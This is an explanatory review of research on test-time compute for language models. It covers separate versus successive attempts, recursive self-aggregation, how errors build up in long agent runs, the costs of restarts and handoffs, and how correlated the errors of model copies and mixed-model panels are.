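In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that their models, including QwQ and several versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, became clearly less accurate on AIME problems when such a limit fell below about 16,000 tokens. Sharma and Chopra used different models, which may have needed fewer tokens. But if many of their separate attempts reached the limit, their result mainly shows that one long attempt beats several unfinished ones, much as in the graph problems.

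There are other reasons to treat the size of the lead with caution, though the direction of the result is more reliable than the individual figures. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. The paper's tables are also inconsistent in places. For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025 with six steps, one table gives the chain 60.0 per cent, while another gives no more than 50.0 per cent under any of seven voting rules.

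Zeng and colleagues also compared coverage at equal numbers of generated tokens, and separate attempts achieved much higher coverage than revision. They prompted models to continue reasoning for 40 more steps on AIME problems. Accuracy fell with more revision in QwQ and the smallest DeepSeek model, while the larger models improved at first and then levelled off. Revision corrected a wrong answer less than 10 per cent of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept its original wrong answer in 72 per cent of revisions. A few revisions still raised that model's final accuracy, whereas voting between two solutions could not, because a majority vote needs at least three to help.

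The studies matched different things:

| Study | What was equal | What still differed |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Number of solutions | The models thought less on each retry |
| Rance and colleagues | Number of attempts | Critiques and summaries added to the cost of chains |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | Total tokens | Short chains could not complete the search |
| Sharma and Chopra | Maximum total tokens | Separate attempts had to stop at 4,096 |
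| Zeng and colleagues | Generated tokens | Each token costs more to produce in a longer context |

Rance and colleagues also plotted coverage against price and found a similar advantage for switching models. None of these measures includes waiting time, which is shorter for separate attempts because they can all run at once.

Comparing methods by number of solutions counts a short retry the same as a long fresh attempt. A short retry saves money if the model is reusing sound working, but is a fault if the model has stopped exploring. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, report such a saving with three small Qwen3 models on competition mathematics. They showed each model its full previous solution, described only as "a previous attempt", and told it to solve the problem independently. These chains of attempts were more accurate than a majority vote among separate attempts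 and used 68.6 per cent fewer tokens.

Gu and colleagues also showed models only the latest solution, but their chains did worse. The results may differ because of the prompt, how the studies measured resource use, or both.

### When revision stops helping

Wu and colleagues describe revision with two rates. The fix rate, f, is the chance that a retry corrects a wrong answer, and the break rate, b, is the chance that it spoils a right one. If accuracy is now a, then after one more retry it is

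- a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

If f and b stay constant, accuracy moves towards f/(f + b). For example, if f is 10 per cent and b is 5 per cent, the limit is 67 per cent, so revision would help a model that starts at 50 per cent and harm one that starts at 80 per cent. In practice, f is likely to fall as the chain continues, because the model is stuck on a growing share of the problems that remain wrong.

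*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition and compares methods by their cost in dollars, including every call used to criticise answers or choose between them. On 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 76.7 per cent right with a single answer, at 5.1 cents per problem. One round of criticism and revision gave 80.0 per cent at 9.6 cents, and writing three separate answers and choosing one gave 86.7 per cent at 17.6 cents. For Qwen3-Next-80B, both methods did slightly worse than a single answer. These differences are only a few problems each, which is too few to establish which method is better value.

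The same experiments show that a poor selection step can hide the value of separate attempts. On 100 programming problems, five models each wrote three programs per problem and then judged which to submit. On average, this scored 8.6 points worse than writing one program, partly because the judging step sometimes returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases changed the loss to a gain of 3.6 points without generating any new programs. Choosing by the public examples instead of the model's judgment raised the number of correct submissions from 376 to 453 out of 500.

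Some tasks do not allow a clean restart. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, an agent's wrong action changes the accounts and files that the next attempt would use. Yang and colleagues therefore had models write several separate plans but carry out only one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 48.7 per cent of tasks when working normally, 51.2 per cent when choosing between two plans, and 34.4 per cent when it stopped every two steps to review its own work. A user who wants independent attempts at such a task needs a way to start each one from the same state, such as a separate copy of the environment for each attempt.

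### Combining separate and successive attempts

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, combined the two arrangements in a method that needs no outside checker. Rance and colleagues later used it as the mixing method in their tests. It works as follows:

1. N fresh copies each write a solution.
2. Each of N new calls receives the problem and K solutions drawn at random from the current set, and writes an improved solution.
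3. The new solutions replace the old ones, and the previous step repeats until there have been T sets.
4. The system submits a random solution from the last set, or the most common answer in it.

If K is 1, each solution builds on a single earlier one, so the method is ordinary successive revision. Even raising K to 2 improved results significantly. A solution with a wrong answer may contain a correct step that another lacks, and a new call can combine the two solutions. Keeping N well above K slows the loss of variety, because each call receives only part of the set.

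With N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10, the method raised the score of Gemini 3 Flash on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, from 37.8 to 59.3 per cent. The lower figure is the model's ordinary score, so part of the gain may come from using many more calls. But in tests with the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the method also beat strategies that used only separate attempts or only successive ones.

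Rance and colleagues found that runs settled faster when they mixed solutions. About 73 per cent of these runs entered an attractor within four states, compared with about 44 per cent for summaries and 45 per cent for self-criticism. But their outcomes depended less on luck. When two runs on the same question had both settled, only one of them had found a right answer about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 19 per cent for the other methods. Starting from several separate solutions seems to give each run a fairer sample of what the model can do before it settles.

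A larger starting set can also lower accuracy. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* tested the method with GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems. Raising N from 8 to 128 lowered final accuracy by 6 points and took about 16 times as much computation. The model was supposed to write a complete program, but it occasionally tried to call a tool to test its code instead. Later calls with such a response in their input were more likely to produce another, so the fault spread from round to round.

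One possible reason a larger set could be worse is that it is more likely to contain a rare fault at the start, which can then spread. If 1 response in 100 has the fault, a set of 8 has an 8 per cent chance of containing at least one faulty response, while a set of 128 has a 72 per cent chance. Whatever the value of N, each solution appears in K of the next round's contexts on average. If a call with the fault in its context copies it with probability c, one faulty response leads to about K × c in the next round, and the fault spreads if K × c is above 1.

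*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) limited the spread of the fault by scoring every response after each round and passing on only the better half. This also made larger sets more useful.

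## How mistakes build up in a long-running instance

A chain of retries keeps working on the same question and may settle into an attractor. In most long tasks, however, the steps differ and each depends on earlier results, so a mistake at step 12 can still affect step 90.

A mistake can affect later work through the record or through the world. The record is everything in the context about what has happened so far, including the instance's actions, their results and its own comments. The world is the files, data and decisions that those actions changed. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent (a model that acts through tools) that builds a database table without excluding deleted entries. Every later analysis that uses the table will be wrong, whoever does it. The faulty query also stays in the agent's context, and the agent may copy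 it into the next query. Clearing the context would remove the faulty query but not correct the table.

### When each mistake makes the next more likely

If an instance gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, that probability is 90 per cent for ten steps, 37 per cent for 100 and 13 per cent for 200. It falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

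Now suppose that the chance of a mistake starts at 1 per cent and rises by one percentage point with every mistake already made. If M is the expected number of mistakes so far, the next step adds 0.01 + 0.01M. M + 1 therefore grows by 1 per cent per step, and after n steps

- M = 1.01ⁿ − 1

| Steps | Runs with no mistake | Mistakes per run, constant p | Mistakes per run, p falls with each mistake |
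|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 13% | 2.0 | 6.3 |

The share of flawless runs is the same in both cases, because p stays at 0.99 until the first mistake. All the extra mistakes occur in runs that already contain one. After 200 steps, those runs contain 7.3 mistakes on average instead of 2.3. The effect therefore matters most in tasks that can still succeed after a few mistakes but not after many. It also makes runs of the same model less alike, since one may finish without a mistake while another makes many.

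### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested whether real models behave like this. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and give the new total. The dictionary and instructions stayed in the context, so the model didn't need outside knowledge or a plan of its own. Most of the models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

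A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Errors carried forward therefore did not count as new mistakes, but accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on.

The growing length of the context could have caused this fall. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

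Larger models handled long histories better, but not errors in them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also became less accurate as its error rate rose, possibly because models continue patterns in their context. The same tendency that lets them follow examples in a prompt may lead them to produce more wrong totals when the history is full of them.

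Of the remedies the researchers tried, the most successful was thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before each answer. The Qwen3 thinking models were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training rewards correct answers, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The system also deleted their old thinking traces, and the new traces did not refer back to earlier answers. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering its accuracy.

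But thinking models can still be affected by their history. Qwen3-14B gave 147 twice to the ordered-triples problem, even though it was thinking before each answer. The running-sum task requires a new calculation at every turn, whereas a retry repeats the old question with a complete solution already in the context to copy.

Removing old turns also helped. The researchers gave Gemma 3 12B a sliding window that kept only the latest turns, and the model lasted longer as they shortened the window. The running sum suits this method because each step needs only the previous total from the history. However, a window cannot correct a total that is already wrong, and in many tasks it would discard something a later step needs.

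Telling the Gemma models to recheck their total at every turn improved their accuracy at first, but the checks filled up their context sooner, and accuracy then dropped more sharply. The same instruction barely helped the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check itself.

Majority voting gave only a marginal gain, far less than step-by-step reasoning did. At each turn, the researchers sampled several answers from Gemma 3 12B, using about as many tokens as reasoning would have taken, and kept the most common one. All the answers were based on the same history, so errors in it could make all of them wrong at once. The researchers did not test a vote among copies that had each carried out the whole task in a separate context.

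Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning outside this artificial task, in a published collection of failed agent runs. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. These estimates are rough because the researchers looked for repeated mistakes, which an agent may also make when a task is too hard for it.

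### One wrong value carried forward

An instance can also carry a single mistake forward without making any new ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records, one at a time. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had received so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. The count was never wrong in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps.

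Serval then changed one count in the model's history to make it 10 too high. About 20 steps later, the count was still 10 too high in all 20 runs. The model had correctly added one each time, so anyone who compared each line only with the line before would have found nothing wrong. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

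Irrelevant text could also make the count go wrong, even when no error had been planted. When Serval put a block of unrelated prose before each message, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, but the sums were not clearly affected. In a later test of 200 steps, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs with this block alone, and in none when an exact reminder followed the block each time. With neutral text of the same length in place of the reminder, 19 runs failed.

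A single reminder did not reliably correct the count. Of the fifteen runs that received one straight after their first error, five never returned to the true count, and four returned to it and kept it to the end. The other six recovered only for a time or ended too soon to judge.

These results come from one small model and one simple task, and the reminders came from a program that knew the true count. They suggest that a value needed by many later steps should be restated often from a reliable source. If an agent relies on its own last mention of the value and that mention is wrong, it will carry the error into later steps.

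### Separating the record from the world

In both experiments, the total or count existed only in the context, so correcting the context was enough. But if an agent has changed a database, editing its context doesn't undo the change.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied the two routes separately. They stopped agents partway through their tasks and saved the context and the exact state of the world. They could then change one without the other and let a model continue. The main results come from GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

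Their first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, after looking up the right entries. In each of 319 saved states, the agent had already entered a wrong value. The researchers left the grid unchanged and gave the model one of four versions of the record. They scored the model on the next two or three entries that were missing or wrong.

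| Record that the model received | Entries right at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited, with the mistake visible | 50% |
| Edited to show the agent entering the correct value | 44% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Unedited, plus a note identifying the mistake and giving the correct value | 66% |

The edited record and the helpful note both contained the correct value, so both should have helped if the model simply copied values from its context. Instead, the edited record made things worse, perhaps because it presented the entry as finished while the grid still held the wrong value. This can't explain the nearly two-thirds of the loss that was on other entries, for which Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation. The note and the edit also differed in more than whether they were true, since the note came as a message from the user and the edit changed the agent's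 own action.

Their second experiment used AppWorld, the set of tasks in simulated apps. They stopped the agent just after it wrote to a database. They then varied whether the message in the agent's record reported success or failure, and separately whether the database contained the change. The table shows the share of tasks the models then completed.

| Message in the record | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
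|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The models did about equally well after a true message, whether it reported success or failure, and worse after a false one of either kind. A false report of failure can lead an agent to repeat a step that had already worked. In tasks where the original step had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical second row in 51 per cent of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4 per cent after a true success message.

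The two messages differed in detail as well as in truth, because only the failure message stated explicitly whether any data had changed. This may explain some of the difference in results. The dependence on the state of the database was clear in six of the eight models the researchers tested.

The researchers created the mismatches in AppWorld, where every successful write they checked had really taken effect. On AgentCE-Bench, misleading records arose without the researchers creating them. Agents declared 1,074 of the original runs finished, and 393 of those contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as entered. The tool was right that the value had been entered, but its confirmation did not show that the value was wrong.

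### Failures in longer agent tasks

Wang and colleagues studied more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on web browsing, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks. They lengthened the tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks. Success rates held steady or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few additions in web browsing, but later in operating-system and database tasks.

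They sorted the failures into seven overlapping types. Four also occur in short tasks: misreading the environment, misunderstanding instructions, making false assumptions and planning badly. Poor plans were among the main causes of failure. They can do harm both by staying in the context, where they guide later steps, and by shaping the files the agent builds.

The other three types occur mainly in long tasks:

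- **Accumulated errors.** A command fails without a clear warning. The agent treats it as successful and runs other commands that depend on it.
- **Forgotten instructions.** The instruction is still in the context, but the agent stops following it. For example, a shopping agent filters for new products and much later puts a renewed one in the basket.
- **Lost information.** The history outgrows the context, and the system cuts or summarises it. An agent scrolling through a list of contributors loses the figures it saw earlier.

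A shorter context might make forgotten instructions less common if it still includes those instructions, but it makes lost information more likely. The relative frequency of the types is uncertain because a language model did most of the labelling. Its labels scored 0.84 for agreement with one person's on 40 runs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two human experts agreed less with each other, scoring 0.61.

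### Do long runs fail in the same way each time?

Separate copies are more useful if they fail differently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and several universities, measured this by giving each task to the same model at least 30 times. They split the error on each task into two parts:

- error = bias² + variance

Squared bias comes from the error that all copies share on the task, and variance comes from the residual error. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes differ from run to run while its average answer is right. When errors are measured as squared distances and the model has no overall bias across tasks, error-incoherence equals 1 − ρ.

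The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. On GPQA, a set of science questions, incoherence was higher for questions that took more reasoning. On SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in real software, it was higher for tasks that took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so difficulty could explain this pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the runs on each task into a longer and a shorter half. The longer runs were about as successful as the shorter ones, but their failures were much less consistent.

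This still does not prove that length causes inconsistency, since a run may become long because the model has already gone wrong. Allowing the models more reasoning slightly reduced incoherence in all but Claude Sonnet 4. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a step-by-step optimisation procedure, and incoherence rose as the procedure went on. The variance in that experiment was between different starting points. The models always chose the most likely token, so two copies with the same starting point would have followed the same path.

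Self-conditioning could contribute to the inconsistency because it concentrates mistakes in the runs that happen to go wrong early. Hägele and colleagues did not test this or any other mechanism.

If long runs fail mainly through variance, averaging the answers of several copies should remove a larger share of the error on long tasks than on short ones. But averaging does not reduce bias, and on GPQA bias also rose with the length of reasoning, though more slowly than variance. Suppose that short tasks have a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.05, while long tasks have 0.20 and 0.30. Averaging ten copies reduces the error on short tasks by 30 per cent, from 0.15 to 0.105, and on long tasks by 54 per cent, from 0.50 to 0.23. The remaining error is still more than twice as large on the long tasks.

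The study tested averaging only with o4-mini on GPQA. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers combined, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. This confirms the formula for multiple-choice questions, but not the prediction for long tasks. Programs cannot be averaged as probabilities can, so the benefit of producing several would depend on how one is selected. The prompts also contained different sets of example questions, which added to the variance, so copies with identical prompts might differ less.

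Hägele and colleagues also consider this kind of averaging impractical for agents acting in the world, because the world usually cannot be reset between attempts. Repeated attempts in AppWorld face the same obstacle.

The measurements therefore support using separate copies for long tasks when each copy can work in isolation and there is a good way to pick the best result. The study did not measure how much a user would gain from doing so.

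### What a restart removes and what it loses

A restart stops self-conditioning by giving the instance a context without its old mistakes. In the model with rising error rates, 200 steps in one context produced 6.3 mistakes on average. Restarting every 50 steps would reduce this to 2.6, and restarting every ten steps would reduce it to 2.1, close to the 2.0 expected if past mistakes had no effect. Every restart also has a drawback, and the first few bring most of the benefit.

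The result also depends on whether the user resets the context, the files or both.

| What the user resets | What the instance has to work with |
|---|---|
| Context only | Any faulty files, without the history that might explain them |
| Files only | A record of work that no longer exists |
| Both, to the same earlier point | A matching record and files, without any sound work done since then |

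Resetting only the files creates the same mismatch as a false success message in AppWorld, which gave the lowest success rate of the four combinations. Resetting both avoids this, but any mistake made before the chosen point remains.

Compaction partly restarts an instance by replacing its history with a summary. If the summary lists a faulty step as finished, it resembles the edited record on AgentCE-Bench, which models did worse with than the unedited one. Pakhomov and colleagues changed single entries and did not test a working compaction system, but their results still favour a summary that names known mistakes and the repairs they need over one that omits them. Checking the summary against the files would also catch mistakes that the instance never noticed.

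Even an accurate summary loses some of what the instance had learned. *Handoff Debt* (2026) is named after the extra work a coding agent has to do when it takes over a task without enough information from its predecessor. The new agent may repeat tests, reread files, break something that was working or misjudge what its predecessor intended. Recording failed approaches is especially useful when the successor is another copy of the same model, because it may well start with an idea that has already failed.

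Restarts can also make the parts of a project inconsistent. Suppose an instance decides to store all times in Greenwich Mean Time and writes half of a booking system that way. If the notes leave out this decision, its successor may use local time in the other half. Each half could pass its own tests, but bookings would appear at the wrong hour. A continuing instance would have the decision in its context but might still fail to follow it, as with the forgotten instructions that Wang and colleagues describe.

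Restarting from a summary can also remove the chance to notice a contradiction. Suppose an agent reads at step 20 that a company has 4,812 customers, and at step 170 produces a table with 4,790. An instance with both figures in its context could notice that 22 customers are missing, though it might not, because models are unreliable at connecting distant parts of a long history. In Serval's ledger on one of the two test machines, the model missed 20 of 80 repeated codes that had first appeared 150 steps earlier, and 8 of 80 from 300 steps earlier. But an instance that restarted at step 100 with only a short summary could not find the discrepancy unless the summary included the first figure or the instance went back to that figure's source.

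## How often copies make the same mistake

A restarted instance, like any parallel copy, still has the weaknesses in the model's weights. Researchers can measure how much this matters by asking many copies the same questions, comparing their errors, and repeating the comparison with different models.

### Thirty copies of one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič made the largest such measurement. The earlier formulas use their split of error into shared and residual parts. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi problems from 15 open-weight models with 3 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model answered each problem about 350 times, in teams of 2 to 30 copies with the same prompt. The problems were hard for these models. Depending on the model, 12 to 34 per cent of single answers came within a factor of about three of the truth, and 30 to 63 per cent were off by more than a factor of 100.

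The copies were independent in only one of the two senses. On a fixed problem, the residuals of two teammates had a correlation between −0.010 and 0.032, so the copies behaved like independent draws. Over the whole set of problems, however, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so one copy's error on a problem strongly predicted another's.

At that correlation, 30 copies count as about 1.1 independent answerers. Averaging their answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7 per cent compared with a single answer, and by 5.4 per cent for the model that gained most. To measure how much the shared error limited this improvement, Fortuna and Bertalanič repeated the calculation with a random sign on each error, which keeps the errors the same size but removes any common direction. In that calculation, averaging 30 answers reduced the error by 74 to 79 per cent.

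All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, with the crossover at about two million for the typical model. This pattern accounted for a median of only 17 per cent of the variance in shared error, and most of the rest was particular to each problem.

A set of 500 problems from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, gave a similar correlation of 0.887. The correlation was lower, at 0.733, on 15 questions about how many objects a container holds. On those questions, using 30 copies of GPT-OSS-20B instead of one reduced error by 21.7 per cent, the only large gain in the study. The median model's error fell by only 2.1 per cent, and 15 questions are too few for a firm conclusion.

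These figures describe fairly small models answering quickly. Eleven of the 15 models had fewer than 15 billion weights, thinking modes were off, answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, and the temperature was 0.4. The correlation may be lower for models that reason at length, since Hägele and colleagues found that errors on science questions varied more between runs when the reasoning was longer. Nobody has repeated the Fermi experiment with a frontier model.

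### Attempts to reduce the shared error

Fortuna and Bertalanič checked whether the low temperature explained why the copies were so alike by running four of the models again at temperatures of up to 1.0. The spread of answers within a team more than quadrupled, from 0.100 to 0.438 orders of magnitude, but the answers still centred on nearly the same wrong values, and the error of the team's average changed by about 1 per cent at most.

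The copies also debated. Each copy twice read its teammates' answers and revised its own. In teams of five, the spread of answers fell by 93 per cent. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies ended up with the same number on at least half of the problems. Yet the variance of the shared error fell by a median of 0.9 per cent.

| Method | Average error, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
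| One copy | 2.281 |
| Average of five copies | 2.251 |
| Average of five copies after debate | 2.233 |

Errors are measured in orders of magnitude, and any above five count as five. The average error was 2.281 before debate, which means being off by a factor of about 190. Debate reduced the average error by 2.1 per cent, which brought the factor down to about 170, but the whole procedure took fifteen times as many generations as a single answer.

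Even that small gain may not have come from exchanging answers. In a second experiment, copies that reread only their own answer improved at least as much as copies that read their teammates' answers, but the first group's answers moved further apart instead of converging. Reading teammates' answers produced the agreement, while the improvement seems to have come from taking a second look. A software fault showed some copies in 22.5 per cent of the teams a wrong version of a teammate's number, but excluding those teams did not change the result.

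Changing how the models produce their answers looked more promising, though the evidence is thin. In a team of five different models, giving each model its own method of estimation, such as setting upper and lower bounds or starting from a known quantity, reduced the error by 4.6 per cent. The reduction was no longer statistically significant once Fortuna and Bertalanič corrected for having tried six prompt changes. In a trial on 150 problems, skipping one of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B reduced its error by about 11 per cent. Every copy skipped the same layer, so the benefit came from altering the model rather than from making the copies differ.

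Fortuna and Bertalanič also reduced error a little by fitting a straight-line correction to problems with known solutions and applying it to the others. With the correction, the typical team of 30 had 4.3 per cent less error than one uncorrected copy, compared with 1.5 per cent less without it. The correction removed the models' general tendency to guess too high, but not their shared errors on individual problems.

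### From copies to different models

If the shared error comes from the weights, the obvious remedy is to use models with different weights. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how far this lowers the correlation between errors, using right-or-wrong scores on five sets of mathematics and science questions. The average correlation was 0.68 for one model sampled repeatedly, 0.52 for three sizes of Qwen model, and 0.47 for models from four different developers.

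Two studies of models as judges give lower figures. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, asked seven models to check claims about products, such as a laptop stand's colour, against the product descriptions. Each model was given three different prompts, making 21 judges.

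| Study | Answerers | Error correlation | Ceiling on n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Same model | 0.906 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Different models | 0.591 | 1.7 |
| Liu | Same model | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Liu | Same family, different sizes | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| Liu | Different developers | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| Kohli | Nine models | 0.391 | 2.6 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | Seven models, three prompts each | 0.36 | 2.8 |

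Only rows from the same study are directly comparable, because the tasks differ and the Fermi correlations measure the size and direction of errors, while the others measure only whether an answer is wrong. In the two studies that tested both copies and different models, the different models' errors were clearly less correlated. But even at the lowest correlation in the table, any number of answerers amounts to fewer than three effective votes. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 effective votes, and the first five provided 90 per cent of that.

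Using different models can still help more than adding copies of one model. On AIME 2024, the correlation was 0.76 within a model and 0.41 between models from different developers. By the n_eff formula, 32 copies of one model would count as 1.3 independent answerers, and four models from different developers would count as 1.8.

Choosing a different developer matters less than choosing a different model. Liu found that errors were less correlated on average among models from different developers than among the Qwen models, but this held on only two of the five question sets. On the other three, the Qwen models' errors were slightly less correlated. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of judges from the same developer and 0.39 for other pairs. The most correlated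 pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different developers.

The average correlation stayed between 0.39 and 0.40 when Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the possible labels and raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Scarinci and colleagues compared two panels of three judges. The panel of three models with one prompt each was right 91.8 per cent of the time, and the panel of one model with three prompts was right 89.9 per cent of the time.

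### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

When a study compares only a few models, those models may happen to be unusually similar. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong.

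| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same basic architecture. Agreement also rose with accuracy. In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to the HELM results, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60 per cent of their joint errors. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74 per cent.

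In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, using a different measure. Kim and colleagues describe this measure as adjusting for accuracy, treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and using the probabilities that each model gives to the options. A user who replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones will see fewer errors, but the two models may share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

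Part of this may have a less worrying explanation. Some wrong options are more plausible than others. A weak model may choose an absurd one, while a strong model errs only by choosing the most plausible. Two strong models would then agree on their few mistakes without sharing a particular flaw. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish this kind of agreement from a shared flaw.

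Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to correct for wrong answers that attract many models. They ran 38 models five times each on ten sets of questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide, then measured how far the pair's shared errors exceeded the level this predicts. The excess averaged roughly 0.14 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum). The correction is incomplete because it uses each model's overall error rate, so two models that both fail on the hardest questions still score above chance.

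Tieman and Markou also tested whether a user without a set of marked questions could find models that fail differently. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended requests and compared them in two ways. One was distance in meaning, measured with embeddings. This did not help, since the excess of shared errors was 0.141 for the pairs of models closest in meaning and 0.139 for the pairs furthest apart. Homogeneity and error correlation are therefore separate in practice as well as by definition.

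The other comparison used a file-compression program. Texts that compress much better together than separately share patterns of wording and order. After adjusting for how often each character appears, Tieman and Markou found an excess of 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 among those with the least similar. When they held accuracy and distance in meaning constant, the relationship was weak but was in the same direction on all ten sets of questions. They did not test whether a panel chosen by this method gives better answers.

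Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which different models' choices overlapped more than independent choices would, but less than those of identical copies. Twenty firms ranked the same applicants for the same job description, and each interviewed its top quarter. About 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview if every firm ranked at random, compared with 75 per cent if every firm used the same ranking. With 20 different models, around 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so these exclusions may not all be errors.

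### When a mixed panel beats a single model

The measurements suggest that mixing models should help somewhat, but studies that count correct answers seem to disagree with each other. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Liu found that the most common of 32 answers from Qwen3-235B was right 43.3 per cent of the time. A panel with one answer each from Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 was right 70.0 per cent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found that a vote among 15 models did worse than the best single model. On 305 multiple-choice questions, the vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5 per cent of the time.

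Much of the conflict arises because the studies compare the panel with different baselines. Qwen3-235B was not the strongest model available for AIME 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 63.3 per cent with a vote among 12 of its own answers, solving only two fewer problems than the mixed panel. Liu also ran a fairer test, comparing mixed panels with repeated samples from one model, averaged over all four models. In that test, mixing added 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points on AIME 2024, but its effect on AIME 2025 and the science questions of GPQA ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

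The Colombian study, by contrast, compared the panel with the best of 15 models. The average model was right 74.6 per cent of the time. The vote did almost ten points better than that and beat 11 of the 15 models. Kohli's results are similar. On the main set of sentences, the nine judges averaged 67.5 per cent, the best judge scored 71.8 and the vote scored 72.0. On two further sets, the vote scored 6.5 and 2.5 points lower than the best judge. Kohli points out that earlier research in favour of panels had compared them with the average judge.

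The relevant comparison depends on whether the user knows which model is best. Finding out requires testing the models on tasks with known answers that resemble the user's own. Without such tasks, a vote among several models protects the user against having picked a poor one.

#### Unequal accuracy

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member even when errors are independent. Suppose three models are right 90, 70 and 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right 86.8 per cent of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the stronger one. If all three were right 80 per cent of the time, the majority would be right 89.6 per cent of the time.

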